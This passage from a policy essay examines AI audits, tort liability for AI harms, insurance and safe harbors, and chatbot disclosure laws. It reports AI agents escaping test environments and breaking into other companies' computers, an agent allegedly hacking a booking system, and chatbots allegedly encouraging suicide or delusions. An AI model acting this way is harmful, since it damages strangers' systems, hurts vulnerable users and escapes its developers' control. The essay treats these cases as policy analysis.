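If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result could also have decided that the law didn't apply and kept the audit private.

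New York City officials had looked at 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller's review of the city's work, found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. So the low numbers that Wright and colleagues found can't all be due to employers whose tools the law didn't cover.

Illinois decides whether a company needs an audit by its revenue and the computing power it used, which officials can check. This avoids one of New York City's mistakes, which was to let the requirement depend on the company's opinion of its own product. But the company still selects and pays the auditor, the arrangement that worked so badly in Gujarat.

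### Taking the choice away from the company

Illinois's ban on payments that depend on an audit's result stops the crudest form of pressure, but an auditor still knows it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. Brundage and colleagues make the same point and wanted progress toward other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. At level 3 and above, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

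The small number of frontier developers makes the problem worse. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. A firm that audited four frontier developers of equal size and did nothing else would get 25% of its fees from each. Other work could reduce that share, but the firm would still be anxious to keep all four developers as clients.

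A legislature could copy most of the Gujarat rules. Developers would pay into a common fund, and an agency would randomly select an auditor from the license holders with the right skills and no conflict of interest. The fund would pay the auditor a fee fixed in advance. Collecting the money would require little new administration, because Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of running its law, and the federal draft would let CAISI collect fees. Random selection would also make it harder for officials to send a hostile auditor to a company they disliked.

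A second team would then repeat part of some audits. How often it needs to do so depends on what a dishonest auditor stands to gain. Suppose a false report is worth G to the auditor in future business, and getting caught costs it L. If q is the chance that a second team checks the report and d is the chance that the check exposes it, a purely selfish auditor will be honest only when

q × d × L > G

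Suppose a false report that pleases the client would bring an auditor $1 million in future business, losing its license would cost the auditor $5 million, and a check exposes half of all false reports. The second team would then have to check more than 40% of audits to make false reports unprofitable. If an agency assigns the auditors, pleasing a client brings much less future business, so fewer checks are enough.

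The comparison with Gujarat does not hold for the value of d. A technician can measure a smokestack's emissions again and compare both readings with the legal limit, but two honest experts may disagree about whether an AI company takes safety seriously, and neither can prove the other wrong. Repeat checks would work best on test results, logs and records of who approved a release. For more subjective judgments, Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

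### Checklists, shortages and secrets

Rules that make audits easy to repeat can also make them shallow. Once companies know exactly what an auditor will check, they can satisfy each item without becoming safer. Official standards also often take years to revise, while AI changes within months. Brundage and colleagues would set the goals of an audit and let auditors choose their methods, as security specialists do when a company hires them to break into its systems. But when auditors have that discretion, companies that can choose their auditors will look for lenient ones, so it is safer for an agency to assign them.

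Keeping auditors independent also requires someone to oversee them. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of publicly traded companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to inspect audits and revoke auditors' credentials. Under the federal draft, CAISI would play much of this role.

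There may not be enough qualified auditors. A full audit needs people who understand AI evaluation, computer security, company management and specialist subjects such as biological weapons. Many of the best-qualified people own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, but let other contributors hold shares if they disclose them. They also suggest training academic researchers, and having a lead auditor assemble specialists from several organizations. There are so few frontier developers that even auditing each one twice a year would take only a few dozen audits. Deadlines can still make the shortage worse. Companies that have four weeks to hire an auditor under the White House accord may well choose firms they already know.

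Audits could expose trade secrets, especially if one auditor works for several rivals, but companies already show confidential information to financial auditors and potential buyers. Illinois lets a developer require auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to copy documents. Researchers have also tested secure computing systems that let an evaluator examine a model while protecting both sides' secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute took part in this work, which has been tried only on small systems. If a company still refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Otherwise, companies could hide their most embarrassing information without consequence.

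The most serious objection is that a bad audit can be worse than none. In Gujarat, an official who trusted the old reports would have left most of the violators alone. Even honest audits can mislead people who read "passed" as "safe." Brundage and colleagues propose that every report state its assurance level, the model version and settings it covers, and the changes that would invalidate its conclusions. A level 1 audit would then lapse when the company gave its model powerful new tools. These precautions would matter even more if lawmakers let an audit shield a company from lawsuits, because a few weeks of testing could then prevent people harmed by the model from suing.

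## Would legal liability make developers more careful?

Lawsuits give a company a reason to be careful even when no auditor or regulator is watching. They work best for harms of ordinary size, where the victim can find the responsible company, prove the case and collect the money. They do much less to prevent a catastrophe, because a company that could never pay for the damage has little financial reason to spend more on avoiding it.

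### One break-in under three legal rules

Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent on its own servers. The agent gets onto the internet, breaks into the computers of a company that has never dealt with the developer, and deletes the company's records. The company can sue the developer under tort law, which lets people claim compensation from someone who harmed them even if the two had no contract. What the company must prove depends on the rule the court applies.

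| Rule | What the victim must prove | Where the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and that failure caused the damage | Showing that better precautions would have stopped the agent |
| Product liability | The developer sold or distributed a defective product, and the defect caused the damage | The developer never sold this agent |
| Strict liability | The agent caused the damage | Courts rarely apply the rule to a useful technology |

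Under any of these rules, the company first has to find out whose agent it was. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) reports that OpenAI took nearly a week after the Hugging Face breach to realize that its own models were responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. A smaller victim might never have learned whom to sue.

Negligence is the rule most likely to apply. The company might argue that the developer carelessly left its test environment connected to the internet. The developer couldn't defend itself just by showing that its rivals did the same. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs didn't have one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost.

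Causation may be harder to prove. The company must show that the agent did the damage and that the damage would not have happened if the developer had been careful. If the developer skipped a week of safety tests, the company must show that those tests would have revealed that the agent might break out, and nobody can establish that by tracing the agent's decision through its weights. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that courts can cope with this. When negligence raises the risk of a particular kind of accident and that accident then happens, some judges let the jury infer that the negligence caused it. The law professor Anat Lior similarly said in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining its software.

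Whether a victim can recover its losses also depends on the kind of damage. An agent that deletes records has destroyed something, but even if it only reads them, the victim may spend a great deal on finding out what happened and securing its systems. Ramakrishnan describes almost exactly this case and concludes that tort law currently offers no compensation, because negligence generally doesn't cover purely financial losses. Hugging Face, which rebuilt machines and replaced credentials after its breach, might have trouble recovering those costs.

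The federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, may not help either. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask in *AI Gone Rogue* whether it can apply when the intruder is an autonomous agent. On August 4, 2026, a federal appeals court held in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity that an agent is "a tool, not a person" under this law. Only a person can intentionally access a computer, and in that case the person was the user who sent the agent shopping. According to Techdirt, most commentators doubt that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the law in the summer's incidents, since no human decided to break in.

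So the victim may be worse off because its attacker was software. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI would have been liable, according to a comment in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. A forum post, *We should push for no fault liability*, proposes treating an AI's acts as the company's own. One reader replied that negligence law already makes OpenAI pay for the damage, but that is true only if negligence law covers that kind of damage. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said his company would not sue for now and asked lawmakers to update the law.

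Product liability wouldn't help our imaginary company, because it applies to products that someone has sold or distributed. It doesn't cover a thief's use of stolen model weights, and it probably doesn't cover a model published without a commercial motive. It is more useful when a customer's agent does the damage. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that focusing on defects in the product, rather than on the developer's often opaque practices, encourages safer design from the start. But product liability is closer to negligence than it sounds, because influential guidance for American judges has recommended since 1998 that they judge designs by weighing risks against benefits, as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* explains. And developers don't design a model's weights the way engineers design a brake. If the real mistake was too little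 testing, or an employee who ignored an alert, asking a jury to imagine a better design could confuse it.

Strict liability would be the simplest rule for the victim. Courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives, and Porcaro wants them to treat advanced AI the same way. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that courts probably won't if they see AI as socially useful. Ramakrishnan adds that judges usually apply the rule only to uncommon activities, and only to the people who carry them out, not to those who sell dangerous things to others. The limit on suing sellers wouldn't protect the developer in our example, because it was running the agent itself.

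Ramakrishnan also thinks a general rule of strict liability would be bad policy. Developers don't collect all the benefits of a useful model, so making them pay for every harm would make them too cautious. If they had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a common medicine, they would train their models to refuse such questions, even though most people who ask have good reasons. This objection is strong against strict liability for a chatbot's answers, but much weaker against strict liability for agents that break into strangers' computers, since nobody benefits from the break-in.

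For cases like that, Ramakrishnan proposes a middle course. If a model does something that would be a serious wrong in a human, such as theft, that behavior alone should be enough evidence of negligence to put the case before a jury. A judge could go further and make the developer prove it was careful. This seems the best of the available rules for our example, because the developer has the logs and the victim doesn't. Ramakrishnan also recommends a second change, which would still be needed to cover victims whose losses are purely financial.

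When a customer is using the agent, several companies may share the blame. By August 2026, there was a real case similar to Klein's imaginary restaurant assistant. According to Axios, a man in Australia asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The person who lost the place might blame the user, the company that customized the agent, the cloud provider or the developer of the model. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that no single rule suits all such situations, and that courts and legislatures should choose between negligence, product liability and strict liability depending on the setting.

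### What the courts have decided

The first important American cases concern conversations with chatbots. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued the maker of a companion app after her teenage son killed himself. A federal judge in Florida let her main claims go ahead in May 2025. Ramakrishnan reads the ruling as holding that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes that question as still open. The parties settled before the court decided whether the company was liable.

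In Raine v. OpenAI, filed in August 2025, the family of a teenage boy alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. They say OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch the model a day before a rival product from Google. OpenAI says that it tested the model thoroughly and that the boy was already mentally ill. As in the break-in example, the difficult questions are whether the developer was careless and whether more care would have changed what happened.

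Many more suits have followed. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or endorsed suicide (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* reported that the families still did not know whether they could hold the company legally responsible. OpenAI also failed to stop a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI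 Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

Eight state attorneys general also filed coordinated cases against OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the claims resemble ones that Meta had recently settled. A state suing over deceptive business practices has an advantage over a grieving family because it generally doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular death.

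These cases show that AI developers can't count on getting suits dismissed early, but it isn't yet clear what a developer must do to avoid losing one. A company could release several generations of models before an appeals court decides the question, and a settlement like the one in Garcia gives other developers no rule to follow.

### Klein's worry about another exemption

The social media exemption that worried Klein is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996. It prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but usually not the company.

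The exemption is a poor fit for chatbots, because they compose their own answers. Section 230 doesn't protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating the information. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, have said that it does not cover generative AI. A company might still argue that its model only repackages what other people wrote, but that argument is more plausible for a search summary than for months of intimate conversation. A 2023 Senate bill would have explicitly excluded generative AI from the exemption, but Congress didn't pass it.

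Section 230 has not ended any of the suits described above. Google also failed to get a defamation case over its AI's false statements about the activist Robby Starbuck dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Developers have also invoked the constitutional right to free speech as a defense. The judge in Garcia declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. A widow in the Florida State case is now fighting the same defense (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). So Klein's fear has not come true, but a higher court or a new statute could still create an exemption.

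### New statutes in Europe and the United States

Europe has moved further than the United States toward treating AI as a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts can presume the defect or the link if the claimant shows that it is likely. They must also presume a defect when an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, a rule similar to the one Ramakrishnan wants for American negligence law.

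The company in our example could not claim under the directive, which allows claims only from individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially.

A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove for any victim, including businesses. Courts could have ordered disclosure and presumed that a developer's breach of duty had caused the harm. The European Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025. If an escaped agent damages a European company's systems, the company therefore depends mostly on the ordinary law of its own country. England has no AI liability statute so far, though a group of legal experts published a statement in July 2026 on how existing private law applies, according to Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world*.

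US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would settle the argument about whether a chatbot is a product by classifying AI systems as products, and it would let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. But because it follows the same basic approach as existing product law, it might also fail to cover an agent that escaped from an internal test.

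The Great American AI Act, the draft bill that would license auditors, would for three years displace state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. It would leave generally applicable laws alone, so ordinary negligence law should survive. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, warns that no earlier statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody can be sure how courts will interpret it. A special state liability rule for training frontier models could be displaced.

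### Evidence from medicine and cars

Economists have studied malpractice suits for decades, with mixed results on whether they make doctors more careful. Harvard researchers who examined New York hospital records from 1984 estimated that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a claim. If people harmed by AI sued as rarely, developers would pay for only a small part of the harm they caused.

Even so, the threat of being sued seems to have some effect. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five states that, between 2003 and 2005, limited damages for losses such as pain and suffering. Patient safety in those states' hospitals gradually declined compared with that in other states. But some of what doctors do to avoid lawsuits apparently doesn't help patients. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found that US military hospitals spent about 5% less on treating active-duty patients, who could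 not sue over their care, with no measurable harm to their health.

AI developers may respond more strongly to liability than doctors do. Most doctors have insurance that pays their damages, and their premiums often don't depend much on their own records. A frontier developer is more likely to pay damages itself. But liability could also lead to the kind of waste that Frakes and Gruber found in medicine. A chatbot that recommends a lawyer or a doctor in every answer might protect its developer in court without making anyone safer.

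Lawsuits can also make developers more careful by uncovering information. Ramakrishnan cites research on car recalls that private lawyers helped start by investigating defects. He also cites several studies that found companies fear a lawsuit's damage to their reputation more than the money. The Raine family's claim about the rushed safety evaluation has already had some of this effect, though no court has ruled on whether it is true.

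### How liability can discourage testing

The same search for evidence also gives companies a reason to avoid creating it. If a developer tests its model for a danger and finds it, lawyers can later use the report to show that the company knew. A jury may then add punitive damages, which punish the company on top of compensating the victim. If the company never ran the test, the victim has less evidence. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious flaw, because society depends on developers to discover the risks of their own models. Strict liability wouldn't remove the problem, since evidence that a company knew about a danger would still make it pay more.

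A legal duty to test would help a good deal. A developer that skipped a required evaluation could no longer claim ignorance, and the missing report would count against it. Liability therefore works better alongside mandatory evaluations than as a substitute for them. Although Ramakrishnan defends negligence law, he also calls for regulation before harm occurs.

Critics of liability often warn that it would discourage developers from publishing model weights. Strict liability could do so, because the developer would remain responsible for copies it can no longer control, including copies that help defenders and researchers. But the need to prove causation also gives developers a reason to publish. If a criminal downloads the weights, victims may never find out which model was used in the attack, whereas use through the developer's own service may appear in its logs. A developer that worries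 only about lawsuits could therefore prefer to publish the weights, even though this is the riskier form of release. A negligence standard partly offsets this incentive, because a court can consider whether publishing that particular model was reasonable.

### When the damage is greater than the company can pay

In theory, liability makes a company treat other people's losses as its own. If a likely accident would cost strangers $10 million, and the company expects to pay that amount, it will spend $1 million to prevent the accident. This reasoning fails when the damage is more than the company owns, a situation in which economists call the company judgment-proof.

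Let p be the yearly chance of a disaster, H the harm it would cause and A the most the company could pay. Then

society's expected loss = p × H

company's expected payment = p × A, when A is smaller than H

Suppose a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cause $1 trillion of harm. It costs society an average of $1 billion a year, but a company that can pay at most $100 billion expects to lose only $100 million a year. A precaution that costs $300 million a year and halves the risk would be worth buying for society, which would save $500 million a year. It would save the company only $50 million, so a company that cared only about money would decline it.

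Some frontier developers are worth far more than $100 billion on paper, but much of that value would disappear after a disaster. Their managers may also care about more than money. The calculation shows only that the threat of damages wouldn't give them enough reason to act.

Strict liability doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. Under strict liability, the company pays after a disaster whether or not it took the precaution, so the precaution saves it only $50 million in expected payments, by making a disaster less likely. Under negligence, a company that takes every reasonable precaution owes nothing, so if courts judged perfectly, the precaution would save it the entire $100 million expected payment. Neither saving is enough to justify spending $300 million. If the precaution cost $80 million, however, the company would take it under negligence but not under strict liability.

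Ramakrishnan makes the same argument with a starker example. A developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability it has no financial reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it.

### Trying to close the gap

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants courts to make companies pay some of the damages before a disaster happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes punitive damages for near misses, which are smaller accidents that the company can pay for but that could have turned into something much worse. The Hugging Face breach might qualify, since the models could have changed source code that many other organizations rely on.

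In the example, the company does not pay $900 million of the $1 billion that its risk costs society each year. If the same weakness also had a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing a near miss, punitive damages of $9 billion per near miss would add the missing $900 million a year on average. If the $300 million precaution halved the chance of both near misses and disasters, it would save the company $500 million a year, so the company would buy it.

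The proposal depends heavily on near misses being common. If they were as rare as the disaster itself, each award would have to be $900 billion, which the company couldn't pay either. Weil accepts that his scheme can deter large disasters only if they are linked to smaller, more likely ones. An AI that behaved well until it was powerful enough to do enormous damage wouldn't cause smaller disasters first. Weil also concedes, writing for LawAI, that liability can't make a leading developer pay for provoking its rivals into a dangerous race.

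American courts would probably resist awards on this scale too. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, a $9 billion award would be 900 times the compensation. The jury would also have to estimate how likely the accident had been to become a catastrophe, and experts' estimates of this differ by large factors.

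According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil would combine punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance, and would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. Halving a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing $600 billion is worth $300 million. The company in the example would therefore buy the $300 million precaution only if its own money and insurance together covered at least $600 billion, and nobody sells a policy close to that size.

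Many insurers are moving away from covering AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy language for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. In July, Claims Journal reported growing interest in AI exclusions. Insurers can handle a steady stream of separate accidents, but thousands of their customers may use the same model, and one flaw could produce claims from all of them at once.

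These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, not the companies that train frontier models. They could still leave a victim with less to collect, for example when a small firm's AI agent causes damage that the firm's policy doesn't cover. A legislature could require insurance for ordinary accidents, as states do for drivers, and insurers would learn from the claims which precautions work. But requiring developers to insure against a trillion-dollar disaster would effectively ban any model that might cause one, because they couldn't buy the policy.

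The nuclear industry offers another model. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of each American reactor buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, the owners of all the reactors contribute. Their combined liability is capped at about $16 billion, but as Kierans and colleagues observe, the cap does not reduce the possible harm.

If five AI developers formed a pool and each could pay $100 billion, victims would have $500 billion available instead of $100 billion. The pool wouldn't directly give the company in the example more reason to buy the precaution, which would still save it $50 million. But the precaution would also save the other four members a total of $200 million, so they would want to inspect the company and press it to act. American nuclear operators set up an organization to inspect one another's plants after the Three Mile Island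 accident in 1979. However, the combined saving of $250 million is still less than the precaution costs, and the developers would have to let their main rivals examine their security.

A pool would get victims some money quickly, which is a good reason to have one. But it would make developers more careful only if it kept each member's own payment high. If a legislature copied the nuclear law's limit and capped the whole industry's liability at $16 billion, the company's expected payment would fall from $100 million a year to at most $16 million. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a cap could persuade developers to accept certification. The certification would then have to make up for the caution that the cap removed.

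### The dispute over safe harbors

A safe harbor offers a similar bargain without a pool. The best-known version comes from Dean Ball, a policy researcher who was a fellow at Fathom, an organization that promotes private oversight of AI. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that governments authorize several private bodies to certify developers. If a developer chose to take part and met the higher standard, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models could not sue it under tort law. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, offered certified developers a similar legal defense. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers when professionals such as doctors use their tools, if the developers publish certain information about their models.

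Such protection would benefit developers, but it could also benefit the public. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes immunity as a "carrot" that could encourage companies to be fully open about their practices. Immunity would address the worry that honest testing creates evidence for lawsuits. Ball points out that the standard could cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and that private bodies could update their requirements faster than a legislature.

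His proposal covers misuse by customers, so it wouldn't have protected OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, which involved no customer. But if a criminal used a certified model to attack a hospital, the hospital could sue the criminal, who might be impossible to find or have no money, but not the developer whose safeguards had failed. Under nuclear law, by contrast, Kierans and colleagues explain that an operator remains liable for harm done by outsiders if its security was inadequate.

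Developers could also look for the most lenient certifier, much as Gujarat's factories could choose their own auditors. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, and government would oversee the certifiers. But the risk grows if the certifiers can't be sued either. Bullock thinks that under Illinois's audit law, the uncertain threat of tort liability will eventually be the only thing discouraging companies from hiring auditors who approve everything. The Great American AI Act would remove that threat for the auditors it licenses. If a state then gave certified developers a safe harbor, a careless auditor could certify a careless developer, and the victim would be unable to sue either of them.

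A weaker safe harbor would avoid most of this. Certification could count as evidence that the developer took reasonable care, and the victim could rebut it by showing that the developer hid a test result, changed the model after the audit or ignored a warning. Honest developers would get some protection in return for keeping records, while developers who did any of these things would still have to defend their conduct before a jury.

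## When must an AI say that it is not human?

Since August 2, 2026, companies have had to make sure that people in the European Union know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. In the United States, Congress has not yet passed a disclosure law, but twelve states require a notice from companion chatbots, and California will require one from large companies' customer service bots from January 1, 2027. A notice costs almost nothing, and inspectors can check it fairly easily. But it does little about the problem Klein had in mind, since a company can disclose that its product is an AI and still design it to make users love it.

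### Three separate demands

People who say that AI shouldn't pretend to be human may want any of three things. The first is that AI must not pass as a person in conversation, which a spoken or written notice can prevent. The second is that pictures, recordings and text made with AI should carry a mark, so that people can later find out where they came from. The third and most ambitious is that companies should not design AI to seem human at all, or at least not for children. Klein's fifth priority is mostly about the third.

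The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued for disclosure and marking in "The Problem With Counterfeit People," a May 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*. Counterfeit people are AI systems that simulate a person, whether or not that person is real, according to a critical reply on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions. Dennett called them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*) and wanted to outlaw both creating them and passing them along.

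Dennett compared AIs that pass as human to forged money. A forged banknote harms more people than the one who accepts it, because once forgeries are common, people stop trusting genuine notes. Many banknotes carry a pattern that lets photocopiers detect the note and block copying, and as a remedy Dennett wanted AI output to carry something similar.

The comparison with counterfeit money works well for AIs that approach us as strangers, but badly for AI products we choose to use. A person left with a forged note has lost money, but someone who knowingly talks to a game character hasn't been cheated. It is also easier to mark banknotes, which only a few authorities may issue, than the output of models that anyone can download.

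### Can people tell the difference?

People often can't tell an AI from a human in short written chats. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports two randomized experiments on separate groups of participants. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then decided which was the person. If judges could not tell the two apart, they would pick the program about half the time. They picked GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, 73% of the time. With the same instructions, Meta's Llama 3.1 was picked 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from an even split. GPT-4o, a baseline without the persona, was picked 21% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23%.

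GPT-4o's low score suggests that a capable model does not automatically pass as human. The experiment can't show how much the persona contributed, because GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are also different models. But the result fits Klein's claim that a model's personality is a design decision.

Judges might do better with more than five minutes, but they knew that one of their two partners was a machine and were trying to identify it. Someone who answers a call from the bank usually isn't trying to work out whether the caller is a machine.

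### What triggers a notice

California's first bot law, which took effect in 2019, was aimed at fraud. It applies to automated online accounts only when someone intends to mislead people about what the account is in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A bill to widen the law had stalled in committee as of August 2025, according to Legilist's *AB 410* (2025).

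Later laws dropped the requirement of intent. The table draws on the texts of California's companion chatbot law, SB 243 (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025), New York's companion law (AGORA, *New York Senate Bill S3008C*, 2025), and California's customer service law (GovBuddy, *AB 1609*, 2026). The information on the European fine comes from ComplianceHub.Wiki.

| Law | When a notice is due | Repetition | Remedy |
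|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law (2019) | Someone uses a bot to deceive people about a sale or a vote | None | Prosecutors rely on general consumer law |
| California SB 243 (2026) | A reasonable person would take the companion for a human, or the company knows the user is a minor | Every three hours for known minors | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
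| New York companion law (2025) | Always | At the start, at most once a day, then every three hours | Attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
| California AB 1609 (2027) | A reasonable person is likely to take the customer service bot for a human | None | Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000, then $10,000 for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (2026) | Always, unless it is obvious | None | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

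New York's duty has no conditions, but it applies to few products. A system counts as a companion only if it remembers earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and keeps up a conversation about personal matters. A general chatbot that doesn't ask such questions could fall outside the law. California's broader definition includes any humanlike system that can meet a user's social needs, but a company can still argue that nobody would mistake its product for a person.

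*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that ten other states have passed companion laws and that all twelve require disclosure. Washington's law goes furthest on disclosure. When it takes effect in 2027, companies will have to prevent their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, including an adult.

In Europe, the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI was never delayed, although many people expected a delay because the EU was amending the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* explains that it granted only one extension under Article 50. Generative systems already on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026, to start marking their output in a form that software can detect. That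 extension has now expired.

### Laws on how human a chatbot may seem

California and New York went beyond requiring notices in the autumn of 2026, though mainly to protect minors. California's Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, whose family is suing OpenAI over his death. According to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026), OpenAI supported the law. From July 2027, companies must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from telling a child that it is human, conscious or capable of emotion. They must also try to prevent it from expressing romantic interest, flattering the child excessively, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. By default, a child can use the chatbot for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits.

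This is close to what Klein asked for, but his worry about AI companions manipulating what people buy was not confined to children.

The text of the law, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), seems to leave a six-month gap in which California would require no regular reminder for children. It deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, including the three-hour reminder, and sets no later date for the deletion, so those duties should lapse on January 1, 2027. The replacement, a notice repeated "periodically during extended interactions," doesn't begin until July 1. Companies would still have to correct a misleading impression that a chatbot is human during the gap.

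*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that a new New York law bans a dozen "unsafe" features, including posing as a human, for users under 18 from January 1, 2027. *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that the ban also protects users whose age the company hasn't checked, and that the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. A company that wants to offer adults a more humanlike companion will therefore have to check their ages, which reduces their privacy. The law exempts customer service bots only if they can't respond on other topics. Many of these bots run on general-purpose models that can discuss almost anything, so companies may have to restrict them to qualify.

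China's rules depend on the kind of service, not the user's age. Five government bodies published measures on humanlike AI services on April 10, 2026, which took effect on July 15, according to Latham & Watkins' *China introduces rules for AI companion*. The measures limit how models may behave and hold providers liable, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. A December 2025 draft also covered customer service bots, but according to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, the final text applies only to services that offer sustained emotional interaction.

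Five major chatbot bills are pending in Congress: the CHAT Act, the GUARD Act, the SAFE BOTs Act, the Youth AI Privacy Act and the CHATBOT Act. The GUARD Act, as introduced in the Senate in 2025, would require a notice that the chatbot is not human at the start of every conversation and every 30 minutes after that.

The preemption clause in the Great American AI Act could weaken some of the state laws, though it would spare rules on offering AI products to the public. The Future of Privacy Forum expects a chatbot law to be easier to preserve if it covers how companies offer their products than if it requires changes to training or design. A required notice at the start of a chat would probably survive preemption, but a duty to stop a model from claiming emotions would be at greater risk because companies may need to retrain the model to comply.

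### One phone agent, two customers

A hotel chain with $2 billion in annual revenue, most of it American, might use a human-sounding AI voice agent to phone guests whose bookings have changed. The agent could call one guest in Fresno, California, and another in Hamburg.

If the Fresno call takes place in December 2026, none of California's bot laws clearly requires a notice that the caller is an AI. The 2019 law covers online accounts used to deceive people, but a phone agent that accurately reports a changed booking is not an online account and is not being used to deceive. SB 243 excludes bots used only for customer service. Two older sets of telephone rules may apply, though neither was written to make AI callers identify themselves. California requires calls from automatic dialing devices to open with a live person asking for consent to play a recording, but it is unclear whether this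 covers an agent that generates its speech during the call. Federal law restricts calls with artificial voices, which the Federal Communications Commission said in 2024 include AI voices, but those restrictions mainly concern consent.

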